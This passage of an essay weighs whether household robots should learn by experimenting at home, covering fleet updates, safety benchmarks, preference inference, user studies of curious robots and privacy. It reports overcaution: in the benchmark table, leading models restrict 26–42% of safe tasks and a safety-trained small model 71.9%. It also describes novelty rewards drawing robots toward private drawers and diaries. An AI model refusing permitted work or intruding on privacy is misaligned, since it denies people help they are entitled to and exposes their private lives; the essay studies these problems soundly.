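AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the company's account of the 16-robot project, opens with a robot arriving in a kitchen where the counter is slightly higher than in the laboratory and the cocktail shaker is transparent. A fleet can prepare a robot for many such differences. If one kitchen in 1,000 has a drawer that sticks in a certain way, a fleet of 100,000 robots will encounter about 100 of these drawers. The shared policy can learn to pull gently and, if nothing moves, brace the cabinet before pulling harder. A robot that later encounters such a drawer may then open it without having practised on it.

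Fleet learning helps much less if the problem exists in only one home. The central computer can easily miss a few attempts at an unusual latch among millions of others, and a change that helps with the latch might make the policy worse elsewhere. Robots of the same model can also perform differently on the same task. During the 96-robot run, two succeeded in most of their attempts while two others failed in most of theirs. A robot with a slightly misaligned wrist may need corrections that would make the other robots perform worse.

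A robot can adapt in some ways without experimenting. It can learn where the plates go or which step is loose by being told or by noticing during a job, and it can remember this without changing its policy. Supporters of the fifth view can accept that kind of memory, but they would not let the robot work out how to open the latch by trying 40 different pulls.

If the owner wants the robot to master the latch, a short training visit may be enough. Lei reports that one to three more hours of training adapted policies to changed conditions, with an average success rate of 86.7%. A technician could run that session and test the result before leaving. The small corrections in *Learning from Fleet Experience* would suit such a visit because they leave the maker's tested model in place.

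### Testing an update and sending it out

A robot that learns on its own could, in principle, correct a mistake the same evening, and a fleet can be almost as quick. In an eight-hour run, Wang and colleagues measured a median of 41 seconds for a recording to reach the central computer and 38 seconds for a new policy to reach the robots. They describe no safety test between the computer publishing a policy and the robots loading it. Omitting that test is reasonable with staff standing by, but a robot in a home should not change its behaviour several times an hour without one.

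Such a test has to be large to catch rare accidents. If an update makes a robot break something once in every 1,000 jobs, a test of 120 attempts, the number used in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, would miss the fault 89% of the time. The maker needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The fleet of 96 completed 24 attempts a minute, so it could run that test in about two hours. A single robot would need about 200 hours, and a household would have to put up with the testing every time the robot changed itself. This may be the strongest practical argument for the fifth view.

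Updates sometimes make robots worse. Training with the fleets of four and eight robots reduced performance at packing phones. In an earlier stage of the same study, a policy's performance at assembling a stool fell from 63.3% to 1.7% after it was trained on one robot with human corrections, possibly because the policy had adapted too closely to one machine and one operator. A routine test would catch failures this obvious.

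A fault that the test misses reaches every robot. If 100,000 robots each do 30 jobs a day, a fault that breaks something once in 1,000 jobs causes 3,000 breakages a day. A maker can limit the damage to about 30 breakages a day by sending the update to 1,000 robots first and restoring the old version once somebody notices the pattern.

When robots learn at home, each mistake affects only one house, but the total number of breakages may be no smaller than with fleet learning. If 1,000 robots in a fleet of 100,000 taught themselves the same bad habit, they would also cause about 30 breakages a day. The maker would then have to search 100,000 different policies for the cause, and restoring one robot's old version would not fix the other 999.

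Testing a fix and gradually releasing it to the whole fleet might take days. In the meantime, the owner can keep the household safe by telling the robot to leave the decanter alone. The robot can obey at once, without learning how to handle the decanter.

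## Can household harm be specified in advance?

An owner can protect the decanter by telling the robot to leave it alone, but only after realising that it is at risk. The five views first disagree about how much household harm people can identify before it happens. Enforced limits depend on identifying harm in advance, because a robot can respect a limit only if someone has written it down or the robot recognises it on sight. If both methods miss many harms, home robots must rely more on permission gates and testing across a fleet.

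### What a sensor can register before the act

| Harm | What a sensor can register beforehand | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Excess force | Contact force as it builds up | How much force an unfamiliar object can bear |
| Spills and heat | Weight and temperature, with the right sensors | Much of the danger, if the robot has only an ordinary camera |
| Damage to a keepsake | The object's shape, material and position | What the object means to its owner |
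| A rearranged desk | The position of every sheet of paper | Whether the positions matter |
| A frightened child | Where the child is | How the child will react |

Manufacturers can already write limits for force, spills and heat. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) lists such limits, drawn partly from industrial safety standards. They cover how much a robot may lift, where it may go, which fragile or liquid things it may handle, how hot those things may be, and whether it may touch a plugged-in appliance. None of these limits depends on who owns an object or how anyone feels about it.

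A robot that photographs a desk before touching it can put every sheet back without understanding the arrangement, but it can't restore a keepsake it has broken. A child's fear often shows only after the robot has started to move, so stopping when the child cries limits the fright but doesn't prevent it.

Designers can write rules to make up for what the sensors miss. They might forbid the robot to touch anything framed or handmade, or to move within two metres of a child. These rules would prevent much harm, but they would also stop the robot from clearing away a child's handmade paper hat after a party. They also would not protect a chipped mug that belonged to somebody's father.

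### One chair in two homes

Suppose a robot slides a dining chair half a metre to reach a shelf and leaves it there. In most homes, somebody pushes the chair back without thinking. But a blind person who walks through the room from memory could trip over it and break a hip. In both cases, the force, the distance and the condition of the chair are the same, and a penalty for irreversible side effects would be tiny.

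A rule that the robot must return furniture to its place would protect a blind person from falling over a moved chair and delay everyone else by a few seconds. This harm can therefore be specified in advance, but doing so is difficult because the designer has to think of the blind person before the fall, and of everyone else whose home differs from the designer's own.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense limits that are too numerous to list. Its examples include not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. If nobody can list them all, the alternative is a model that identifies harm case by case.

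### Judging a described scene

Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built the first ASIMOV benchmark to test this ability. They had AI models alter photographs of real homes and offices, for example by adding a small child beside the robot, and then write instructions that would be harmless or harmful in the new scene. Other questions came from hospital injury reports. The collection has nearly three million instructions, most of them for training. People labelled about half of the 2,273 test instructions. In most of the tests, a model has to decide whether an instruction is undesirable.

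The model agreed with people most often, 84.3% of the time, when it used a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that another model had generated from many bad situations. Generated rules did better than rules written by people or no rules at all. This gives the second view some support, since it suggests that designers can write down more harms than they would think of unaided. But the model still disagreed with people on about one question in six, and the labels record what a group of voters thought, not what a particular household would accept. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend a universal constitution, because rules need to fit local laws and customs.

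The second version of the benchmark, by Jindal and colleagues, has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 generated images that each come with a limit on what the robot may do. The three largest models they tested named the likeliest injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse as the questions came closer to what a robot has to do:

- The best model judged the effect of a proposed action on the risk of injury correctly 74% of the time.
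- Accuracy in recognising risks was 27% lower on video than on text for Claude Opus 4.1, and 40% lower for GPT-5.
- When a model had to point to objects that the robot could handle within its stated limits, it broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. The most common mistakes of the best models involved the shape and type of the gripper.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also off by up to 0.75 seconds on average when it estimated the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury. A toddler running at 2 metres a second covers 1.5 metres in that time.

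Those models date from 2025. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones. Its benchmark has 1,092 decisions based on a single image and 540 based on a sequence of images, set in homes, workplaces and public places. The model must choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question, continue with safeguards, recover from a mistake or call a person. It scores only if it chooses correctly, identifies any danger and proposes a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. The table gives results for the sequences.

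| Model | Whole decision correct | Went ahead when it should not have | Restricted a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B, a small model built for robots | 9.6% | 88.3% | 1.8% |
| A small model that Cui and colleagues trained for safety | 27.4% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

The large models rarely missed a danger, but they also restricted many safe tasks. In a home, that would mean more refusals and questions. A robot may have to run a small model on board to respond quickly and work without a connection. After safety training, the small model was much more careful, but it restricted most of the safe tasks.

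Recognising a danger also didn't guarantee a good response. GPT-6 Astra's next step or safeguards were inadequate in 27.1% of the sequences where it correctly decided to continue with safeguards and correctly named the danger.

The score also depends partly on the wording of the request. On single images, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% with the image and the instruction, 32.3% with only the instruction, and 13.2% with only the image. A robot practicing on its own has no request to work from, so it may judge its own trials less well than these scores suggest.

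### Putting one value first

Preventing one household harm can also mean allowing another. In *ROBOT VALUES*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested what models do when every available action protects something different. In one scene, a robot is sorting the contents of a storage area into bins for donation or disposal while the owner sits absorbed in a box of mementoes. In another, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching in tears, and the robot can either mop the floor or comfort her.

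The benchmark has 8,707 generated household scenes with 59,612 possible actions. Han and colleagues ran it on ten models used in robotics, most of them small. In the part of the test with no correct answers, the models tended to select actions that favoured safety and fitted in with people's routines, and they often passed over actions that protected privacy. Without correct answers, this part measures a model's priorities, not its ability to recognise hazards.

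The researchers then told each model which value to put first. When the model already favoured that value in the scene, it chose a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When it favoured a different value, it did so 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice. The models did little better when they could correctly identify which value an action served.

This is a problem for the second view even when someone has specified the harm. An owner could tell such a robot to put privacy ahead of speed and see hardly any change. But training can help a lot. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on part of their dataset, its score in the conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78% on scenes it had not seen. Those scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, so the improvement may be smaller in real homes.

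### From judging to acting

These tests give a model a question about a particular scene, but a robot at work must first recognize without prompting that there is something to ask about, often while its moving arm partly blocks the camera.

*IS-Bench* (2025), which has agents carry out household tasks in a simulator, reports that even leading models struggled to notice and reduce risks as they worked, and that noticing them was the main weakness. Prompting the agents to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. Nothing in the simulator changes unless the agent changes it, so the benchmark doesn't cover events such as a toddler entering the room during a task. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting a household robot's unsafe actions, describes safety monitoring for complex homes as underdeveloped.

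Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 to test some of the decisions an agent makes during a task. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands to the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google claims significant gains in following safety instructions and in tests with people nearby. These abilities are useful for a home robot, but the company's claims would be more credible if an outside group repeated the tests.

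*ARC* (2026) also objects that ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model under test conditions but doesn't determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A model could pass every test without having been given one family's rule that the back door must stay shut while the cat is in.

### What an intact vase reveals

Some of that local knowledge may be visible in the home. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have already arranged their homes to suit themselves. If a fragile vase has survived in a busy room, people have probably been taking care not to break it.

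Their robot sees the room only once, when it arrives. For each set of preferences θ that the residents might have, it calculates

probability of this room given θ = sum, over every past that ends in this room, of the probability of that past given θ

The method assumes that people act almost at random when a choice matters little to them and nearly always choose the best option when it matters a lot. It then finds the preferences, θ, that make the state of the room most probable, and adds them to the reward for the robot's task.

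A simpler version shows why the vase is informative. Suppose the robot starts out 50% sure that the family cares about the vase. Careless people knock it over on 1% of trips past it, and careful people on 0.01%. After 200 trips, the vase would still be standing 13% of the time in a careless home and 98% in a careful one. A robot that finds it standing should therefore be 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.13), or about 88%, sure that the family cares. If the vase is still standing after 500 trips, the robot should be 99% sure. If the vase is on a top shelf that nobody ever passes, the robot learns nothing from its survival and stays at 50%.

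Shah and colleagues tested the full method in small grid worlds. Their robot walked around a vase although its task reward didn't include vases. A robot using relative reachability, the side-effect penalty from Krakovna and colleagues, did equally well on the vase test but failed one with a toy train that needed batteries, because the penalty discouraged using up a battery. Shah and colleagues' robot saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running, inferred that somebody wanted it to run, and put in the next battery. This is an advantage in a home, where people use things up every day.

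The method failed when the vase stood away from any route the resident would have taken. The robot inferred almost nothing about the vase and broke it on the way to its own goal. When the robot didn't know where the resident had started, it considered every possible starting point. Some of the routes from those points passed the vase, so the robot avoided it. A curious robot is likely to run into the first problem often, because it goes to places and handles things that the residents leave alone.

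Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic, since the robot knew exactly how its world worked and they had told it which features to consider, such as the number of broken vases. They suggest that a robot could instead explore and compare the results with the room's original state. If many of its experiments end in broken glass and the room had none to begin with, the residents have probably been avoiding broken glass. A household would want the robot to run those experiments in a simulator.

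### Clutter, chips and dust

People don't arrange everything in their homes on purpose. A pile of newspapers may have stayed on the stairs for three months because somebody wants it there, or because nobody has got round to moving it. A robot that assumes people nearly always act on strong preferences will conclude that the family either likes the pile or doesn't much mind it. It may then leave the tripping hazard in place, or put it back after cleaning.

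*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) found little support in experiments with people for the assumption that people most value what they choose most often. Models that allowed for realistic lapses inferred preferences more accurately. With such a model, the robot could consider that somebody meant to move the newspapers and kept putting it off. But it couldn't tell from one look at the pile which explanation is right.

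A robot that mistakenly leaves clutter alone usually does little harm. It can do more harm by mishandling a treasured object that looks neglected. The robot may take the chip in the father's mug as a sign of rough handling and conclude that nobody minds what happens to the mug. It may conclude the same about a dusty box of letters, although the owner may have left the box untouched because the letters are painful to read. The robot can't infer a child's fear of it from the state of the room, because it wasn't there before.

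More evidence would help with some of these cases. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) puts the state of a room into the same mathematical form as a person's praise or punishment, so a robot could in principle combine what it sees with what people tell it. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) uses recordings of earlier activity instead of a single view. In each of its 5,000 simulated test cases, the robot gets three past episodes and a new, incomplete instruction, and has to infer which of 290 preferences applies, such as filling a glass only halfway. A robot that had watched somebody wash the mug by hand and put everything else in the dishwasher would have good reason to be careful with the mug, but it would have to watch the family to learn this.

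### Counting the harms nobody listed

The most direct way to settle the question would be to put robots into homes their makers had not tuned them for and count the unforeseen harms. The makers would publish their list of limits beforehand and leave both the list and the software unchanged during the trial. The robots would still have caps on force and speed. Some would run with a curiosity reward and others without one, to distinguish harm caused by exploration from harm caused by ordinary housework.

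All the occupants would report anything that bothered them, however small. The researchers would then check each harm against the list. If a harm was listed and the robot recognised the danger but broke the limit anyway, the enforcement needs to be improved. If a harm was listed but the robot didn't recognise the danger, as with the full bottle that looked empty, the robot needs better sensors or a better model. Only harms missing from the list count against the claim that designers can specify harm in advance. If 100 robots each practised for 100 hours and caused 50 unlisted harms in total, the rate would be 5 per 1,000 hours. Because one burned hand matters more than 20 misplaced chairs, the researchers should report serious harms separately.

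The same records would show whether a longer list would help. Suppose the homes report 200 harms, and 40 of them are of a kind that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next harm will be of a new kind is then 40/200, or 20%. If that share falls towards zero as more homes join, most new harms will be of known kinds, and designers can rely mainly on enforced limits. If it stays near 20%, new homes keep producing new kinds of harm, and the robot will have to ask families or do its experiments elsewhere.

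Whether household harm can be specified in advance probably depends on the kind of harm. A few hundred homes might be enough to reveal nearly all the unexpected harms involving force and heat. But keepsakes and fears vary from one family to the next, so a list of the harms involving them may never be complete.

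## Will people accept a robot that experiments?

Only a few studies have looked at how people react when a robot does something nobody asked for, and they seem to disagree. People who watched a curious robot on video thought less of it, while people who met one in person mostly liked it better than a robot without curiosity.

### A box nobody asked about

*Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions* (Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2020) reports three online surveys with a total of 264 participants. The participants watched short videos of Kuri, a small wheeled robot with a movable head and blinking eyelids. Eight boxes stood around a room, and a person working at a laptop asked the robot to check one. The robot nodded, drove to the box, tilted its head to look in, and came back to report what it held, such as five pans. In some videos it also looked into a second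 box that nobody had mentioned, but it didn't touch anything in any of the videos.

The idea for the detours came from the same kind of sum as the eight-cupboard example. Depending on the numbers, the best policy ranged from going straight to the requested box to looking into all eight before reporting. Walker and colleagues filmed only single detours, so nobody rated a robot that checks everything first.

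After each video, participants rated the robot from 1 to 5 on pairs of words such as "inefficient" and "efficient", which together gave a competence score. In the first survey, of 72 people, the robot scored 4.30 when it went straight to the requested box and 3.67 when it also checked one nearby. It scored 3.60 when it made the detour before the errand, and 3.46 when the extra box was further away. The differences among the detours were not statistically significant, so most of the drop in score seems to come from making any detour.

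Participants recognised the detours as curiosity, but they found them more intrusive than the direct trip and liked the robot less. Some thought it had made a mistake, and one couldn't tell whether it had reported the contents of the right box. A robot that takes detours during an errand may therefore make people doubt the result. But one participant thought the robot that made the direct trip had missed a chance to note what was in the other boxes.

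Each participant saw both the direct trip and the detours, which probably made the detours look worse than they would have alone. But no participant was waiting for the answer, and someone who is waiting may be less forgiving of detours.

### What an explanation repairs

In the third survey, 120 people saw the robot give different accounts of its detour.

| What the robot did | Competence | Curiosity |
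|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the requested box | 4.36 | 2.80 |
| Checked an extra box and didn't mention it | 3.42 | 3.98 |
| Also reported what was in the extra box | 3.53 | 4.10 |
| Said it had checked because it was curious | 3.58 | 4.42 |
| Said it had thought the contents would be useful to know | 3.76 | 4.23 |

Making the detour silently lowered the robot's competence rating by 0.94 points. Saying that the check was useful recovered 0.34 points, and saying that the robot was curious recovered 0.16. Reporting the contents without giving a reason made no significant difference. Participants also found the robot less intrusive when it cited usefulness than when it cited curiosity, but they found every version of the detour more intrusive than the direct trip.

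This is awkward for the designer of a curious robot, because the explanation people like best may not be true. A robot with a counting bonus looks into a box because it hasn't looked there before, without estimating whether anyone will need the contents. The designer may have chosen the bonus because exploration tends to be useful in the long run, but that is a weaker claim than the one participants heard. A robot like the one Kumar and colleagues built could honestly give the explanation people prefer, since it chooses what to practise by how much the practice would help with tasks people set.

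An obvious benefit also helped. In the second survey, with another 72 people, the robot sometimes looked into the box that the person was about to ask for next. Its competence score was then 3.79, compared with 3.56 for a detour with no benefit and 4.27 for the direct trip. The benefit came moments later in the same video. A household may not make the connection when a robot practises with a drawer in February and opens it smoothly in March.

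In the same survey, a detour to a rubbish bin was the only detour that participants did not rate as significantly more intrusive than the direct trip. This is probably weak evidence of how people feel about detours to bins, because only 13 of the 72 participants mentioned the bin when they described the video, so many may not have noticed the detour.

*You're delaying my task?!* (Carter, Hiatt and Rosenthal, 2022) examines how the order of tasks and a robot's motive affect what people think of the robot. Order made no significant difference in the survey by Walker and colleagues, but a viewer loses nothing when a robot looks in the wrong box first, unlike someone waiting for a painkiller.

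The simplest way to avoid the delay is to have the robot explore when it has nothing else to do. Walker and colleagues suggest that people might accept this more readily than exploration during a task, but they did not test it. These surveys therefore don't show that people would be comfortable with a robot practicing in an empty home.

### When people prefer the curious robot

The most favourable results come from studies in which people dealt with the robot themselves. In *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2021) let 24 people interact with a small ball-shaped robot, sold as a toy version of the *Star Wars* character BB-8. It had no job to do and took no orders. In one condition, the robot kept adapting its movements to increase an intrinsic reward called predictive information:

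intrinsic reward = *H*(future sensor readings) − *H*(future sensor readings, given past ones)

Suppose a motion sensor can give four different readings. The reward is zero if the ball lies still, because the reading never changes, and also if it rattles about at random, because past readings don't help to predict the next one. If all four readings occur equally often and the next one can always be predicted from the current one, the reward is 2 bits. The robot therefore looks for movements that are varied but predictable.

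In the other condition, the robot reacted to people but did not adapt. Participants rated the adapting robot as about equally competent but significantly warmer, which in social psychology means friendlier and more trustworthy. Scheunemann and colleagues hope that warmth will make people want to keep interacting with a robot, but they say this still needs testing. Their robot sensed only its own motion. It could explore by rolling and spinning, but it had no arm to open a drawer and no camera to look inside.

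Doering, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Curiosity did not kill the robot*, built a robot shopkeeper whose curiosity was limited to its job. It first learned how to talk and move from recordings of people interacting. With a live customer, it then chose among actions that were already appropriate, guided by curiosity about how the customer would respond. Participants found the variety in its behaviour more humanlike and rated it more interesting and better overall than a robot without curiosity. This is close to the second view, although the limits here prevented unsuitable service rather than breakage.

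The study closest to housework is *Investigating LLM-Driven Curiosity in Human-Robot Interaction*, in which Leusmann, Belardinelli and colleagues (2025) had 20 people make a mushroom pizza or a gin and tonic with a two-armed robot. Each person worked once with a curious version of the robot and once with a non-curious version. The curious robot asked for the person's name and tastes, poked an opaque bottle to check whether it was empty, and shook a closed container to find out what was inside.

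Fourteen people preferred the curious robot, four preferred the other robot and two had no preference. If the 18 with a preference had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would have occurred only about 3% of the time. But sessions with the curious robot averaged 9 minutes 55 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 39 seconds with the other robot, and people reported more effort, which fits the earlier point that a robot's questions use up attention. The people who preferred the other robot said the extra questions were inefficient and distracting.

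The robot in this study had no intrinsic reward. It was controlled by a language model with written instructions to put the person's wishes first and its own curiosity second. The result shows that people can enjoy a robot with a curious manner, but not that they would enjoy one that practises the same pull 40 times.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What participants did | What the curious robot did | How they rated it |
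|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues | Watched videos of somebody else's errand | Looked into an extra box | Less competent, more intrusive, less likeable |
| Scheunemann and colleagues | Interacted freely, with no task | Varied its own movements | Warmer, about equally competent |
| Doering and colleagues | Dealt with a robot shopkeeper | Varied its service to learn how people respond | More interesting, better overall |
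| Leusmann and colleagues | Prepared food or a drink with it | Asked questions, poked and shook containers | More humanlike; 70% preferred it |

One difference is that the ball was a toy with no job to neglect. The robot in the videos had a clear instruction to do a chore, and participants judged it by how efficiently it carried the instruction out.

Delay can't be the whole explanation. Sessions with the curious kitchen robot took about 50% longer, a far greater delay than one glance into a box would cause, and most people still preferred it, perhaps partly because much of its curiosity served the job. It had to find out whether there was any gin in the bottle before it could mix the drink. It also usually said what it was about to do, whereas Kuri explained itself only afterwards, if at all.

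Taking part may also affect acceptance, since a person who answers a robot's question gets a conversation in return for the delay and a viewer does not. When Leusmann and colleagues asked which behaviours had seemed curious, 90% of participants mentioned social ones, such as asking for their name, and 60% mentioned looking at, poking or shaking things. Self-directed practice in a home would mostly involve handling objects, with little talk, so it may lack much of what people liked about the curious kitchen robot.

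The ratings are also hard to compare. Leusmann, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Validating the Perceived System Curiosity Scale (PSC)*, point out that earlier researchers wrote their own questions about curiosity or adapted questionnaires meant for people. Their scale has 12 items, which ask how much a system seems to explore, investigate and take an interest in people. Researchers who use it can compare how curious two robots seemed, but they will need other questions to find out whether people minded that curiosity.

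No study has directly tested any of these explanations. An experimenter could do so by having a person wait for the contents of a box while the robot makes the same detour in every session. The robot would chat about what it was doing in half the sessions and stay silent in the other half. Other participants would watch recordings of these sessions. This would separate the effect of conversation from the effect of taking part, without requiring a new robot.

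The curious behaviour in these studies put almost nothing at risk, a shared limitation that matters more for homes than any of the studies' differences. Kuri only looked and the ball only rolled, while the kitchen robot handled containers with a researcher sitting beside an emergency stop button. One participant raised the problem by asking whether anybody would want a robot to shake a pan of hot oil.

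### Living with a learner's mistakes

A robot that learns in a home will also fail in front of the people who live there, and they may judge it by those failures. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023), 60 students taught a robot the names of 25 household objects, and the robot then tried to point to objects that the students named. Each student came to the laboratory five times over about 25 days on average, making this the longest of these studies.

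The robot used one of three learning methods. With the simplest, it forgot old objects as it learned new ones, and its accuracy fell from about 50% to 25%. Trust in that robot fell from 2.52 to 1.51 on a five-point scale. With the two methods designed to retain earlier lessons, accuracy mostly stayed between 45% and 60%, and trust held up much better, though it was never high.

Discomfort ratings, by contrast, averaged 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 7 and did not differ significantly between the first session and the last, or between the robot that forgot and those that remembered. So people can lose confidence in a learning robot without becoming uneasy around it, at least when all it does is point. The robot also warned the students before it moved its arm, and they decided what it learned and when, so they had more control than people would have over a robot that chooses its own practice.

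In a home, comfort also seems to depend on how often the robot succeeds. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, showed 112 online participants real test results for robots doing kitchen chores. The higher the success rate, the more comfortable participants said they would be with the robot doing that task in their own home. Descriptions of how the robot might fail did not make participants more comfortable, but most still found them useful. That supports telling people the worst likely outcome when a robot asks permission, even if more people then refuse.

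The researchers also set up a robot arm in a university lobby, where it tried to put soup cans on a shelf and regularly failed. Fourteen people answered questions after watching it. One worried about a can falling on a ceramic tile floor, and another wanted to know whether a failure would damage "anything or anyone".

These findings are a problem for a robot that practises in view of the family. A good curiosity signal steers the robot towards tasks it hasn't yet mastered, so the family would see it fail much more often than it does at its ordinary chores. If they judge it by what they see, practice could make them less comfortable with the robot even as it becomes more capable.

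### Low ratings and fear

The drop in rated competence from 4.30 to 3.67 is a real loss, but 3.67 is still above the middle of the scale. Participants in the video surveys saw the robot only on a screen, so they had no reason to be afraid. "Intrusive" could mean anything from mildly annoying to unwelcome in the house. The surveys therefore show that people think less of a robot that makes detours, but not that such a robot would distress them.

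A parent may find a robot charming and competent while a four-year-old refuses to go into the kitchen with it. An average rating hides the child's fear, especially if only the parent fills in the form. Fear would show up more clearly in what people do, for example if they leave the room when the robot comes in, shut a door they used to leave open, or switch the robot off before going to bed. People who aren't afraid of the robot may still be unhappy about being recorded.

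Small studies can miss the people who would react badly. If one person in 20 were seriously frightened by a robot that picks up and shakes things, a random sample of 20 people would include none of them about 36% of the time. Leusmann and colleagues sought people who were used to technology instead of drawing a random sample, and half of their participants had interacted with robots more than seven times. They found no significant difference in how safe the two versions of the robot seemed, but the result was borderline (*p* = 0.057), and the sample was too small to show that both seemed equally safe.

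The most obvious gap in the evidence concerns children and frail older people. All participants in the video surveys, the kitchen study and the object-teaching study were adults. The first two video surveys included people in their seventies, but watching a robot on a laptop is very different from meeting one on the landing while using a walking frame.

### A trial in real homes

Researchers can't fill these gaps with more videos. *Developing Autonomous Behaviors for a Consumer Robot to Hang Out Near People* (2022) describes a feature that keeps Amazon's home robot Astro near people so that it can offer company or help. Astro's developers argue that they have to evaluate the feature in people's homes, because homes and habits differ, and over a long period, because people experience it several times a day. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to a robot that experiments.

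A trial of self-directed practice could assign homes at random to four groups. In the first, the robot would only do chores. In the second, it would also practise during errands. In the third, it would practise when idle and people were at home, and in the fourth, only when the home was empty. The robots would do the same chores in every group, and the three groups that practised would make the same number of attempts. Researchers would tell every family that its robot might practise, so that the warning couldn't account for differences between the groups.

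The robots would have to be able to break things, because earlier studies left out breakage. The researchers could supply ordinary plates and glasses for practice, keep the robots away from keepsakes, heat and knives, and keep the caps on force and speed. The trial should run for at least two months, because people who are charmed in the first week may be irritated by the sixth, much as people soon stopped responding when Pepper kept offering its hand.

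Everyone in the home would answer a few questions each day, separately if possible. Daily answers are better than one questionnaire at the end, when people may mostly remember the last thing the robot did. For young children, parents and trained observers would record crying, hiding and avoidance. The robot would log each time somebody stopped it, sent it away or switched it off. Guests could leave comments too.

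The trial would need to be large. Suppose somebody asks for the robot's removal in 10% of homes where it only does chores and in 25% of homes where it also practises. The researchers would need about 100 homes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. They would also have to count families who gave up early, because leaving out the people most upset by the robot would make it look more acceptable than it was.

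If people were as comfortable with a robot that practices when idle as with one that only does chores, Walker and colleagues' suggestion would be right, and a manufacturer could solve much of the problem by scheduling practice. If people accepted practice only in an empty home, the robot would need the safeguards for unattended practice. If families disliked even that, perhaps because they found their things slightly out of place when they came home, manufacturers would have a strong reason to do the experiments elsewhere. The researchers should report fear separately in every group, because a high average rating from the adults would not make up for a child being afraid to go into the kitchen.

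## Can a robot learn at home without intruding on privacy?

People who feel safe around a robot may still object to what it sees. They keep private things in bedrooms, drawers and envelopes, where a robot doing ordinary chores seldom looks. A novelty reward is highest for whatever the robot has seen least, so it sends the robot towards the things people have put out of sight.

Suppose the robot applies the counting bonus to whole rooms. On its 400th visit to the kitchen it earns 1/√400, or 0.05. On its first visit to a bedroom it earns 1, about as much as it would get from 20 more kitchen visits. If the software also counts each thing the robot opens separately, then entering the bedroom, opening a drawer, lifting the lid off a box and opening the diary inside earn 4 in total, as much as the robot would get from more than 80 further kitchen visits.

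A curiosity-driven robot would explore a loft full of old paint tins as readily as someone's drawers. Changing what the robot is rewarded for predicting can help protect privacy. A reward for learning about forces runs out after a few dozen drawers, because the robot can then predict how hard to pull the next one. A reward for predicting camera images lasts much longer, because every drawer has different contents.

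### Looking, remembering and sending

A robot can intrude by going somewhere and looking, by storing what it sees, or by sending that record out of the home. If it surprises someone in the bath, they have reason to complain even if it stores nothing. A stored picture can embarrass them later, for example if the robot mentions it to a visitor. Once the picture leaves the home, the maker's staff, contractors, hackers or the police may see it, and the household can no longer be sure of deleting it.

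The five views affect these intrusions differently:

| View | Looking | Remembering | Sending out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the curiosity signal | Less, if the reward ignores how private things look | Little change | Little change |
| Enforce limits | Less, if the limits cover the camera | Less, if they cap storage time | Less, if they block uploads |
| Ask first | Less, and with consent | Slightly more, to keep track of permissions | Little change |
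| Practise in empty homes, zones or copies | More in an empty home, less in a zone | More with a digital twin, which needs a detailed scan | More, if the maker trains in the twin on its own computers |
| Keep exploration out of homes | Least | Depends on the chores | Often more, if the fleet learns from household recordings |

Both local exploration and fleet learning can intrude on privacy. A robot that learns to open a sticky drawer by itself can keep all its data at home, but it has to explore the home to collect that data. If it learns from its fleet instead, it doesn't need to explore beyond its chores, but its maker may want recordings of those chores.

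A robot's maker doesn't need recordings from every home. Figure says it collected no data in its 30 test homes beforehand, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. The private footage came from people who film themselves for Figure, and they could at least choose when to film.

Novelty can also affect which recordings a maker collects. Suppose a robot records 1,000 images during its chores, and 20 of them show something private. If it uploads a random sample, about 2% of the uploads will be private. If it favours unfamiliar images, and the private ones get a weight of 1 and the others 0.05, the share rises to 20 / (20 + 49), or about 29%. Unusual images are often the most useful for training, so a fleet without a curiosity reward could still upload a high share of private images.

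A robot can intrude on privacy even by asking for permission. "May I open the box under your bed?" is a reasonable question in private, but a guest who hears it learns that there is a box. A robot should ask such questions where only the owner of the box can hear or read them.

### Pictures that got out

The best-known leak from a home robot involved pictures taken as training data. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum photographed testers' homes, and gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures. Some of the pictures, including one of a woman on the toilet, ended up in closed social-media groups without any hacking. MIT Technology Review revealed the leak in 2022. The testers had agreed to the data collection, but iRobot and the labelling company both said that sharing the pictures broke their contracts, as SMARTmania recounts.

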